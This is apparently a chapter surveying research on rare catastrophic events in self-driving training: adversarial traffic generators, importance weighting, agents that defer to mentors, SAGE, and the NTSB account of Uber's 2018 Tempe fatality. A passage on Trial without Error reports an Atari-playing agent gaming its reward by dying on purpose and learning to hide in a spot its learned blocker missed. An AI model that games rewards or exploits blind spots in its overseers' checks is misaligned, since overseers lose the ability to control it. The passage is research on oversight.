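In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving policy at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. They found that plain imitation of 30 million examples of good driving was not enough to handle complex situations. Even if each example had been a separate pass by someone at a kerb, and people stepped out once in every 100 million passes, the data would have had only a 26% chance of including a step-out.

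They therefore perturbed the recorded driving so that the network also trained on situations the drivers had avoided, such as collisions and leaving the road. They added penalties for undesirable events and an incentive to make progress. The resulting policy handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car. The penalties matter because plain imitation only measures how far the policy departs from what the driver did, so a small departure that ends in a collision may count no more than an equally small one that takes a bend slightly wide. The penalties do not come from the recordings, so an engineer has to decide how bad a collision is.

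Four years later, researchers at Waymo combined imitation with reinforcement learning in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), training a policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving with simple rewards. They believed this was the first use of the combination in automated driving with large amounts of real human data. They grouped their test scenes by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenes, which the demonstrations covered thoroughly. In the hardest scenes, the combined method reduced failures by more than 38%, though most remained. The policy could learn from the rewards only about dangers that occurred in its training scenes.

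### Searching for dangerous traffic

Simply steering a simulated car into the policy's path produces collisions, but often absurd ones. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, tried to keep the danger plausible. Their method, STRIVE, starts with a neural network trained on recorded traffic. The network gives each vehicle a short numerical code and turns the codes into paths, and typical codes produce typical driving. A search then adjusts the codes to make the following total as small as possible:

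distance from the nearest vehicle to the planner's car + improbability of the codes + change from the recorded scene + penalties for other collisions.

A second search looks for a path that would have avoided the collision. If it finds none, the program discards the scene, since a planner can learn little from a crash it could not have prevented.

The recordings contained no collisions, so when Rempe and colleagues enforced plausibility strictly, the simulated vehicles hardly ever hit the planner's car. They therefore relaxed the improbability penalty for whichever vehicle was closest to a collision. As a result, the traffic model keeps the surrounding cars realistic but has the least influence on the car that causes the crash.

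Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, generate crash scenarios by starting from the crash instead of searching for one. Their method, COSTER, uses a traffic model to choose a place and time, then inserts a new vehicle that is already touching the car. Another network works backwards to reconstruct how the vehicle could have got there.

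In adversarial training, the source of danger changes as the policy improves. ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), alternates between training a driving policy and training an opponent that controls other traffic. Ideally, the opponent chooses paths according to

P(path) ∝ P(path in ordinary traffic) × exp(−the policy's expected reward ÷ temperature).

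This resembles the noisily rational model, except that the exponential favours paths that are bad for the car. At a temperature near zero, the opponent always picks the path it has generated that is worst for the car. This produced a poorer driving policy, probably because the attacks overwhelmed it early in training. A very high temperature produced too little danger to be useful, and a moderate one worked best.

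All three sets of researchers compared their results with a policy or planner that had seen only ordinary recorded scenes:

| Method | Collision rate in hard scenes, before and after | Collision rate in ordinary scenes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 68.6% → 51.4% | 4.6% → 6.0% |
| ADV-0 | 37.4% → 28.9% | 20.9% → 15.9% |
| COSTER | 32% → 22% | 17% → 15% |

STRIVE took its scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded city traffic, and ADV-0 and COSTER used recordings from Waymo. The rows are not comparable with one another because each paper defines hard scenes differently. STRIVE's are collisions it generated, ADV-0's are attacks by its trained opponent, and COSTER's are the fifth of the recorded scenes rated most dangerous by an earlier risk score.

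STRIVE shows most clearly how adding dangerous scenes can make ordinary driving worse. Rempe and colleagues used the generated scenes to tune a planner with fixed rules and a few adjustable settings. The planner had to use the same settings everywhere, and the settings that worked best in dangerous scenes made it too aggressive in ordinary ones. The collision rate fell by 17.2 percentage points in hard scenes and rose by 1.4 points in ordinary ones. If all collisions count equally, the new settings are an improvement only where more than 7.5% of scenes, or about 1 in 13, are hard.

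The hard scenes had a quarter fewer collisions, but the average collision speed in them rose from 10.5 to 13.9 metres a second. If harm grows with the square of that speed, total harm in the hard scenes rose by about 30%.

Rempe and colleagues then gave the planner a second set of settings for dangerous situations and trained a classifier to decide when to use it, based on the previous two seconds of traffic. This reduced collisions in the hard scenes to 54.3% without increasing them in the ordinary ones. Another car usually gives some sign of a dangerous manoeuvre in those two seconds, but a pedestrian standing at the kerb may give no sign before stepping into the road.

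ADV-0 and COSTER also improved ordinary driving, perhaps because their policies still had a lot to learn. A policy that crashes in 17% or 21% of ordinary scenes is far worse than a human driver. These experiments show that training on dangerous scenes can improve a weak policy, but they cannot show how it would affect one that already passes nearly everyone safely. For such a policy, further gains are much harder to measure, and a small loss in ordinary driving would affect millions of passes.

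The quality of the generated scenes also matters. Kim and Choi trained a policy on scenes from an earlier method that places the inserted vehicle at random. It crashed in 38% of the hard scenes, compared with 32% for a policy trained without any generated danger, and it also did worse in ordinary scenes. In the earlier method's scenes, 62% of the inserted vehicles left the road at some point, compared with 10% in COSTER's. Generated pedestrians who move unrealistically, such as by sliding sideways into the road at 30 km/h, would presumably be equally unhelpful.

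### Real crashes and recycled failures

Learning from real crashes is another way to make generated danger realistic. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extracted the paths of 385 road users in 144 crashes from about 1,000 surveillance videos of road accidents, and used them to refine a network that groups similar behaviour. To create a dangerous driver in a simulated scene, a program generated 32 possible paths, kept the six that came closest to the car and chose the one most like known unsafe behaviour.

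They added this selection step to two existing scenario generators, CAT and SEAL, and trained driving policies on the resulting scenarios. They tested each policy in seven settings, two with recorded scenes and five with generated attacks. The share of successful drives rose from 36.8% to 40.4% with CAT and from 39.8% to 42.8% with SEAL. But collision rates hardly moved, going from 28.5% to 28.6% with CAT and from 31.3% to 30.7% with SEAL. Most of the improvement came from cars leaving the road less often. In ordinary scenes, success rose by one or two percentage points.

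The averages also obscure a difference between generated and recorded danger. The average collision rate was 39.0% after training on unaltered scenes and 28.5% after training against CAT, but the success rate in the hard recorded scenes barely changed, from 29.0% to 29.5%. Kim and Choi likewise found no benefit from CAT in their hard recorded scenes. A policy can evidently get better at handling a generator's attacks without getting much better at handling real danger on the road.

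Stoler and colleagues also discarded videos that showed unavoidable collisions or too little of what happened beforehand. This makes sense for teaching avoidance, but a video of a child running out three metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h would probably be excluded on both grounds, even though the driver could have prevented the collision by going more slowly before the child appeared. A policy trained only on avoidable emergencies practises reacting, but near a kerb the main decision is how fast to drive before anyone steps out.

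In *Evaluation as Evolution*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a program that repeatedly looks for traffic that makes the current policy fail, adds those scenes to the training data and retrains the policy. These attacks on the policy become stronger as it improves. Guo and colleagues applied the method to a rule-based lane-following policy. In the scenes used for tuning, failures disappeared under mild attacks and fell by 43% under stronger ones. In new scenes, they fell by 30% to 37.5%. The larger gain in the tuning scenes suggests that part of the improvement came from fitting those scenes.

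Guo and colleagues report that the ride became less comfortable in the tuning scenes under mild attacks, with average acceleration rising by 27%. They report that it fell by 98% and 131% in the unseen scenes, which they interpret as more cautious driving, but these figures are hard to make sense of if acceleration measures how hard the car had to manoeuvre.

### Policies that train against copies of themselves

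Self-play produces unusual encounters without anyone having to write attacks. The same policy controls every road user in a simulator, so the traffic becomes more skilled as the policy does. Rowe and colleagues used self-play to train a policy that drives from camera images. They first used reinforcement learning to train a simpler teacher that received the exact positions of everything nearby. The image-based policy then drove all the simulated road users while the teacher supplied the correct path for each, as the expert does in DAgger. To move from the simulator to real images, they retrained only the part of the network that processes the images.

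They tested the policy, which had trained without human demonstrations, in HUGSIM, a photorealistic driving simulator with four levels of difficulty. Its average score was 38.5, compared with 35.7 for a planner of the same design that had learned from human driving. The gain came almost entirely from the medium level, where the policy scored 51.9 and the planner 34.6. The policy scored lower than the planner at the easy level (67.4 compared with 73.3) and at the extreme level (21.6 compared with 32.5).

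Self-play is fast enough to make rarity less of an obstacle. The simulator can process about 50,000 steps a second on one graphics processor. At ten steps per second of driving, 100 million nine-second passes at the kerb would take about 50 hours at best. But the number of people who step out during those passes depends on how the engineers set up the simulated pedestrians. When training the teacher, Rowe and colleagues varied how much collisions, comfort and other goals counted for each road user, which produced both cautious and aggressive behaviour. Inattention, however, will not arise through practice if every simulated person receives the positions of nearby vehicles and loses points for being hit, so an engineer has to add it, for example by limiting some simulated pedestrians' perception.

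### What oversampling does to the estimated rate

Adding rare dangerous events to the training data can make them look more common than they are. Suppose engineers simulate cars passing pedestrians at the kerb and make the pedestrians step out 1,000 times as often as they do in reality. If the real rate is 1 in 100 million passes, a model of human behaviour trained on the simulations will learn a rate of 1 in 100,000. The estimated harm then rises from 5 cents to 50 dollars a pass, and a planner that relies on the model will slow down for everybody.

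An importance weight corrects for this:

weight = real probability of the event ÷ its probability in the simulation.

Each simulated step-out has a weight of 1/1,000, and ordinary passes have a weight of almost exactly 1. To estimate a rate, an engineer adds up the weights of the relevant events and divides by the number of passes. In 10 million simulated passes, about 100 people step out. Suppose the car hits 30 of them. The estimated collision rate is

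30 × 0.001 ÷ 10,000,000 = 3 in a billion passes,

with a standard error of about 18%. Without oversampling, the engineer would need 10 billion simulated passes for the same precision.

However, to calculate the weight, the engineer must already know the real probability of a step-out. The simulation shows how often the car fails when somebody steps out, but not how often people step out. If the real step-out rate is ten times the assumed one, the car will hit ten times as many people as estimated. Running more simulated passes would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

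Weighting also fails when the simulation makes one kind of danger rarer than it really is. Suppose running children account for half of all real step-outs but only 1 in 10,000 simulated ones. A run of 10 million passes has a 99% chance of containing no running child. The weighted estimate of the step-out rate will then be about half the true value, and nothing in the results will reveal the error. If one running child does appear, its weight of 5 makes the estimate about 50 times too high.

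An engineer training a policy may deliberately leave out the weights. The car should brake for a person in the road however rarely someone steps out, so extra examples improve its response without teaching it anything false. With weights, each added step-out would count for a thousandth as much, and a network with limited capacity would again mostly fit the ordinary passes. ADV-0 omits the weights, since its driving policy maximises reward in the traffic that the opponent creates.

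The exaggeration does affect how the policy drives before anyone steps out, because someone about to step out may look like everyone else at the kerb. For a policy that minimises expected cost, making step-outs 1,000 times too common has the same effect as multiplying their harm by 1,000, from 5 million to 5 billion dollars. An engineer might accept this as a safety margin in a policy, but not in a model of human behaviour, because the car also uses that model's predictions to steer.

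Engineers can also train a human model on the exaggerated data and correct its predictions afterwards:

real odds ≈ predicted odds ÷ oversampling factor.

Suppose engineers oversample step-outs by a factor of 1,000, and the model predicts a 10% chance that a child with a ball will run into the road. The corrected chance is about 1 in 9,000. This correction lets the model learn from many examples which people are more likely to step out, without inflating the overall rate. It works if the engineers oversampled every kind of step-out by the same known factor.

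A search like STRIVE's has no such factor, because it steers each scene towards a collision instead of drawing scenes with known probabilities. STRIVE's search raised the planner's collision rate from 1.2% in the original scenes to 27.4% in the altered ones. The 27.4% rate shows that the search is good at finding weaknesses, but no weight can convert that rate into a collision rate on real roads.

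### Faster safety tests

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) used importance weights to estimate crash rates. They trained simulated drivers to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre near the automated car. To counter the curse of rarity, they removed the moments that were not critical to safety, joined the rest together and trained the network on those. They reported that their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

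If the same speed-up were possible at the kerb, the 300 million clean passes needed to rule out a rate above the break-even would shrink to between 3,000 and 300,000. But the test would measure the car's collision rate among simulated people. Feng and colleagues based their simulated drivers on recordings of normal traffic, and their estimate is unbiased only if those drivers do dangerous things as often as real ones. Cheng and colleagues found that common models underestimated rare deviations in motorway driving, which gives reason to doubt that models fitted to typical driving meet this condition. A test with simulated pedestrians would need a realistic rate of inattention, which engineers do not have.

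*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* notes that methods for finding rare events faster, including this one, have often been used only for testing. This is partly because a test needs events to occur at realistic frequencies, whereas training can benefit from changing those frequencies.

### Catastrophes that the generator leaves out

A generator can only produce the kinds of catastrophe that its designers or its data allow. In Wang, Xiong and colleagues' *KG-ASG* (2026), a system for safety testing, the designers set these limits explicitly. A program picks a type of collision from a prepared knowledge base, then chooses one vehicle to cause it and up to two others to limit the tested car's room to escape. It discards any scene in which the supporting vehicles also hit the car, which makes each crash easier to explain but excludes pile-ups.

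STRIVE, COSTER and the experiments by Guo and colleagues cover only collisions between vehicles. Rempe and colleagues list other road users as future work, as do Kim and Choi. A policy could therefore do very well in all three sets of tests without ever encountering a pedestrian.

A learned traffic model can also exclude events without anyone deciding to. ADV-0's ideal opponent multiplies each path's probability in ordinary traffic by a measure of the harm it does. If the traffic model gives a path zero probability, the result is zero, no matter how dangerous the path is. A very small probability has nearly the same effect in practice, because the opponent can only choose among paths the generator proposes. ADV-0 keeps retraining the generator to propose more dangerous paths, which helps, but the retraining starts from paths the generator has already produced.

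ADV-0 comes with a mathematical guarantee about performance in real traffic, but it does not close this gap. The guarantee assumes that real traffic stays close to the learned traffic model. It then states that

real performance ≥ performance against the opponent − discount × √2 ÷ (1 − discount) × highest possible value × √(average divergence).

The divergence measures, in nats, how far the opponent's behaviour departs from the traffic model. With a discount of 0.99, a common choice, the factor in front of the highest possible value is 140. The guarantee is then meaningless once the divergence exceeds about 0.0002 nats, because the subtracted amount is larger than the whole range of possible performance. An opponent that made a one-in-a-million event happen in 10% of scenes would have a divergence of about 1.06 nats. The formula therefore gives no useful guarantee for the kind of exaggeration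 that makes rare events useful in training.

Tests on dangerous scenes that the generator did not create provide better evidence. ADV-0 used recorded scenes with narrow escapes, hard braking or unusual paths. In these scenes, with other traffic reacting to the car, the near-miss rate was 63% for policies trained with ADV-0 and 90% for policies trained on replayed traffic. COSTER's improvement in hard recorded scenes is further evidence of this benefit. A policy can respond well to an event without having practised that exact event, because braking for one unexpected car is much like braking for another.

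It is less clear how far this applies to other kinds of events. A child who emerges from behind a van is smaller than a car and comes into view later. Engineers could test this by leaving every such case out of the training data and then simulating one. If the car brakes for the child as well as it does for adults who step out in full view, the omission has done little to worsen its reactions. A collision rate estimated from the same generator would still be too low, because it would include none of these cases.

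## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A policy that has never encountered a child behind a van might still detect that the scene is unlike its training data and hand the decision to someone who knows better. If it did so reliably, engineers would not have to estimate the probability or severity of each catastrophe missing from the data. They would need a detector for unfamiliar situations, a helper who knows a safe action, and enough time for the helper to act.

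### Blocking dangerous actions by hand

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a program learn to play Atari games and blocked every catastrophic action before it took effect. The person substituted a safe action, and the program lost points for the attempt. The person's decisions trained a second network, the blocker, which took over from the person after about four and a half hours.

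The researchers defined a catastrophe for each game. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers, and in Road Runner it was dying on the first level. The method prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner it reduced deaths from 5 per 1,000 frames to 1 per 10,000.

Penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them worked less well. A program that lost many points for each catastrophe still caused one occasionally, even in Pong, where the penalty exceeded anything it could win. Saunders and colleagues attributed this to forgetting. After the program had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept drifting between 1 in a billion and 30%, so it had to repeat the mistake to relearn how bad it was. A driving policy that engineers keep retraining on ordinary trips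 could similarly forget how to respond when someone steps into traffic.

The Road Runner program could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. An early version of the blocker prevented this at first, but after 16 million frames the program had learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the blocker failed to detect the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the blocker's training data, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The blocker is itself a learned network, so it can also fail in unfamiliar situations, and a policy will tend to find those failures if they increase its reward.

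The human labour required is

time per observation × (all observations ÷ catastrophic ones) × catastrophic examples needed.

In Pong, each observation took 0.8 seconds and 1 in 166 was catastrophic, so collecting the 120 catastrophic examples the blocker needed took about four and a half hours. If the program had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it would attempt a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the examples would take 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimated that it would take at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges.

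Collecting examples at the kerb would take far more labour. If a blocker needed 120 examples of a pedestrian stepping out, and this happened once in every 100 million nine-second passes, a single observer would have to watch for about 3,400 years. Safety drivers in 100,000 cars could collect the examples in a little over three years, but they often couldn't prevent the collisions. Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes that a person can avert at the last moment, and they note that some driving catastrophes can't be averted this way. Their overseer needed 0.8 seconds per observation in a slowed-down game, and a pedestrian can step from the kerb into a car's path in less time.

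Later methods differ in who decides when to take over. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), HG-DAgger leaves this decision to the supervisor, whereas ThriftyDAgger bases it on measures of novelty and risk. *UniIntervene++* describes a learned program that chooses when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control, with a human as backup. This saves labour but relies on another learned program to recognise the rare danger.

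### Assuming the worst about anything new

A supervisor may fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if she would never take those actions herself. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, raised this objection to human intervention and designed an idealised agent that asks for help instead. The agent considers many world models, each a complete hypothesis about how observations and rewards follow from actions, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It selects the most probable models until they cover a chosen share of the total probability, say 95%, then applies a robust decision rule, picking the policy whose worst-case expected reward across those models is highest.

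The agent can also let a mentor, either a person or a trusted policy, act in its place. It does this when the worst-case value of its best policy is zero, or when the mentor seems likely to earn much more, judging by one randomly drawn hypothesis about the mentor and one about the world.

Cohen and Hutter prove that if the share is high enough, the agent will almost certainly never cause an unprecedented event unless the mentor has caused it first. The designer doesn't need to describe the event or even be able to recognise it.

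The proof compares the true world model with a copy that is identical until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Before the event, every observation fits both models equally well, so uneventful experience never makes the copy less likely relative to the true model. If the share is large enough to include the copy, an action that causes the event has zero value in the worst case, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

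The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum. The models must include everything computable within certain limits of time and memory, and a program within related limits must be able to identify the event. Then

probability of never causing the event first ≥ 1 − (1 − share) ÷ (copy's probability relative to the original × original's initial probability).

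If the original starts with a probability of 10% and the copy is 1,000 times less likely, a 99% guarantee requires a share of 99.9999%. Cohen and Hutter also show that the agent eventually earns at least as much as its mentor while its probability of asking falls to zero, but they give no limit on how long this takes. Nobody could run the agent in a realistic environment, because the computation is intractable.

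Even a perfect version would offer little protection at the kerb. Human mentors drive past people at 50 km/h every day, so the theorem does not rule this out as unprecedented, and a pedestrian could still step out once the car's speed is set. The agent can also change how often it does familiar things. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads earns twice the reward. The agent learns to pick heads more than half the time. Similarly, if a mentor slowed for half the people at the kerb, an agent rewarded for saving time could learn to slow for fewer of them without doing anything new.

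*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a simpler form of pessimism. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. Once it expects high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value of the agent's best plan falls to −1, and also at random moments that become rarer with time. The mentor only has to know a safe action, whereas the overseer of an Atari game had to recognise every catastrophic action.

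Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent matches or beats its best mentor at almost all times in the long run. They also prove that the agent's own choices never trigger an unprecedented event before a mentor does, provided a short enough program can identify the event.

The designer still has to put a price on unseen catastrophes, because L is that price. If a plan earns 1 forever except for a probability p of earning −L forever, its value is

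1 − p × (L + 1),

which falls to −1 when p is 2 ÷ (L + 1). For the mentor to take over at the break-even probability of 1 in 100 million, L must be about 200 million. But the mathematical limit on how far the agent can fall short of its mentors grows at least with the square of L. With L at 200 million, the limit is larger than the worst possible shortfall for the first 10⁵² steps, so it guarantees nothing about performance until then. The agent might do much better in practice.

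### When asking is enough

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) treats the payoff in each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. A low average risk is not enough, because a risk of 1 in a million per round leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million rounds. The goal is for the agent's regret, meaning its total extra risk compared with a mentor's, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

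An agent without a mentor has no hope of such a guarantee, because an untried action could lead to lasting success or lasting ruin, and only trying it would reveal which. A mentor helps only if the agent can apply an answer to more than one situation. The paper therefore assumes what it calls local generalisation:

difference in safety between the mentor's action here and the mentor's action from another situation ≤ constant × distance between the situations.

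Even this condition is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues imagine a range of situations divided into many narrow sections, each with its own safe action, so the mentor's answer in one section doesn't show the agent what is safe in another. An agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds has to guess in most sections. In the long run, it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would.

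A guarantee is possible if the mentor's policy also belongs to a class simple enough to learn, such as one with finite VC dimension when no small group of situations dominates. The agent asks the mentor for help at random moments and learns to imitate the answers. Before acting, it also looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take, and asks for help if that situation is too far from the current one. Imitation keeps mistakes rare, and the distance limit keeps each mistake from adding much risk. The regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks both approach zero, and the agent never has to observe a catastrophe.

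The guarantee improves very slowly when a situation has many dimensions. With n dimensions and T rounds, the guaranteed limit on the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n + 2)). With ten dimensions, halving that limit takes about 4 trillion times as many rounds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) improves the exponent to −1/(2n + 2), which reduces the factor to about 4 million. It also extends the result to agents that must earn rewards in a world where some actions are irreversible. The agent still ends up nearly as good as the mentor and needs less and less help.

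Performing nearly as well as the mentor helps little if the mentor is not safe enough. The 2024 paper calls for a mentor who is almost always safe over the whole period, and suggests that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists. Even if people step into traffic only at the break-even rate, a careful driver who keeps to 50 km/h would almost certainly hit somebody over a year of the fleet's passes, so an agent could match her record and still cause a catastrophe.

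The distance between situations also has to reflect danger. In an example from the 2025 paper, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, the two spots would have to count as dissimilar. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent only needs to measure its distance from the nearest earlier case, which is easier than fully describing what makes situations alike. On a street, though, a ball rolling out between parked cars must count as a bigger change than a van of a different colour. An engineer would already need to know a good deal about which scenes are dangerous to supply such a measure.

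### A driving system that monitors its own competence

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, tested a practical version called SAGE. It computes two signals that the researchers call fear and curiosity. Fear combines the predicted probability of a safety violation, such as a collision, with the uncertainty of the prediction. Curiosity is the gap between the situation that the system predicted and the one it then observed. An expert takes control when

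fear > highest threshold − normalised curiosity × (highest threshold − lowest threshold).

The expert therefore takes over at a lower level of predicted danger where the system predicts badly. SAGE then trains on the expert's actions, giving more weight to those it rates as better than its own.

When the researchers switched SAGE to a new route after 1,000 training runs, fear and takeovers rose immediately and then declined as the policy adapted. They also tested it on scenes based on Waymo recordings, with and without other cars that behaved dangerously:

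| Method | Collision rate, dangerous traffic | Collision rate, ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 43.8% | 21.2% |
| Earlier method with a learned danger signal | 29.0% | 12.4% |
| SAGE | 13.2% | 8.8% |

The earlier method also predicts danger, so it is the better comparison for judging what the expert added. The expert was another policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the results do not show how well a person would take over. Hu and colleagues describe the trained policy as driving without the expert, so the collision rates presumably reflect what it had learned from earlier takeovers, and they do not measure how well asking for help works in the moment of danger.

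Another experiment is closer to the kerb example. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian walked into the road from in front of a parked truck. A standard policy still collided after long training, while SAGE learned to leave more time before a possible collision. But SAGE trained on this danger repeatedly, so the danger was no longer unfamiliar. The simulated car also chose a new action only every half second, and a car at 50 km/h covers 7 metres in that time. Curiosity would come even later, because the system can compute it only after seeing what happened next.

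A small robot trained with SAGE reached its goal in all 80 trials across four indoor courses, moving at about 0.4 metres a second. An imitation method with human corrections succeeded in 70. By the rule of three, SAGE's true failure rate in these conditions could still be almost 4%.

Hu and colleagues warn that fear may be inaccurate when sensors fail or a scene is highly unusual, which could make takeovers late or unnecessary. SAGE's measure of uncertainty may add to the problem. It averages the spread of outcomes that each of several networks predicts, and all of them could predict a narrow spread in a scene that none has encountered. Disagreement between the networks would be a more direct sign that a scene is unfamiliar.

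### Asking before anyone steps out

Once a pedestrian steps into the road, it is too late for the car to ask for help. If a remote operator needs ten seconds to study the scene and reply, a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres in that time. The car has to ask earlier, when it sees something from a distance such as children on the pavement or a crowd outside a bar, and slow down or stop while it waits.

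Stopping for ten seconds costs the passenger about 8 cents of time, and the operator's time costs another 8 cents at the same hourly rate. Slowing to 30 km/h costs 5 cents. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if the operator is likely to provide information that the car lacks. She may recognise that a figure in a costume is a child. But she sees only the car's camera images, so she can't see behind a parked van, and she may not be able to tell whether someone at the kerb has noticed the car. In those cases the car should slow down without asking. More drastic responses can themselves cause harm, as when a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian while pulling over in 2023.

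The car could also avoid the street. A one-minute detour costs 50 cents and slowing down costs 5, so the detour is worthwhile only if it would reduce expected harm by at least 45 cents more than slowing down would. That could be the case outside a bar at closing time, and a route planner can account for it before the trip starts.

### False alarms and familiar dangers

Suppose a detector flags 1 pass in 1,000 as unfamiliar. A fleet that makes 10 million passes a day would send 10,000 requests for help, and if each took 30 seconds, about ten operators working eight-hour shifts could answer them. But if people step out once in a billion passes, the operators would handle about a million requests for every step-out, even if the detector flagged every step-out, and they would probably get used to letting cars continue.

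False alarms matter much less if the car only slows down. Slowing on 1 pass in 1,000 costs an average of 0.005 cents per pass. At the same step-out rate, slowing would pay for itself even if only 1% of step-outs happened during flagged passes, so an engineer can make the detector very sensitive. Saunders and colleagues similarly suggest starting their blocker with a threshold that blocks far too much, then relaxing it until the program can learn the game.

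A novelty detector will miss dangers that look ordinary, whatever its setting. A person reading a phone at the kerb is a common sight in city driving, so the detector won't flag her, and a car that slows only for unfamiliar scenes will pass her at 50 km/h. To justify that speed, engineers still need to know how often people step into the road at familiar kerbs.

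## What self-driving cars on public roads have shown

Automated cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads and have occasionally hit pedestrians. Investigators' reconstructions show which of these collisions involved a wrong assumption about people. Crash rates show how the cars compare with human drivers overall, but not the reasons for any difference.

### The death in Tempe

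On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car's software did as it approached her at about 44 mph (71 km/h):

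| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays in place |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays in place |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between staying and continuing along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays in place |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the next lane |
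| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays in place, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moves into the car's path |

The car's radar first detected her from about 107 metres away. Braking at 1.8 m/s² from that point, about as hard as a driver brakes for a red light, would have stopped the car in time. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of where she had been, which was the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road.

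When the software finally detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the software was supposed to check the danger and look for another path, or the safety operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert her. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

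### What the human model got wrong

Three of the software's rules were assumptions about typical behaviour. It did not consider that pedestrians away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross the road. It expected unknown objects to stay where they were, and vehicles and bicycles to continue along their lanes. Each rule is right most of the time, but together they kept the software from predicting that the woman would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

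The missing goal would have mattered less if the software had recognised her as a pedestrian. It could predict from a pedestrian's movement that she would cross outside a crosswalk, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. This failure of perception led to a failure of prediction because the software discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown which way she was moving even if the software could not identify her.

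Uber's engineers had left out a common behaviour, so a shortage of data does not explain the missing goal. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and the company trained them for such encounters. The omission should have been much easier to correct than an estimate of something that happens once in 100 million passes.

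There was no warning in the road's safety record either, which listed no pedestrian injuries or deaths over ten years. At the 16,800 northbound vehicles a day that the city counted after the crash, that is about 61 million passes, so by the rule of three the injury rate was probably below 1 in 20 million. But almost all those passes were by human drivers, who could see someone crossing and slow down. Uber's car did not expect people to cross, so a record of safety with drivers who did was little evidence that the car would be safe there.

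The braking delay was unrelated to the human model, and removing it would not have prevented the collision. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software detected the emergency. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up. If it had begun braking at once within that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later quadrupled the limit, and with that change immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. A correct prediction a few seconds earlier would have made emergency braking unnecessary.

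After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and let the software consider that a pedestrian might intend to cross outside a crosswalk. The software also kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In the company's simulation, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, and avoided her. Uber tested these changes together on a crash it already knew about, so the simulation does not show how much each one contributed or how the software would handle a different mistake.

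Volvo, which built the car, had also equipped it with a simpler safeguard, automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled it during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but it suggests that the car could have avoided her without an elaborate model of what pedestrians want.

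### The safety operator

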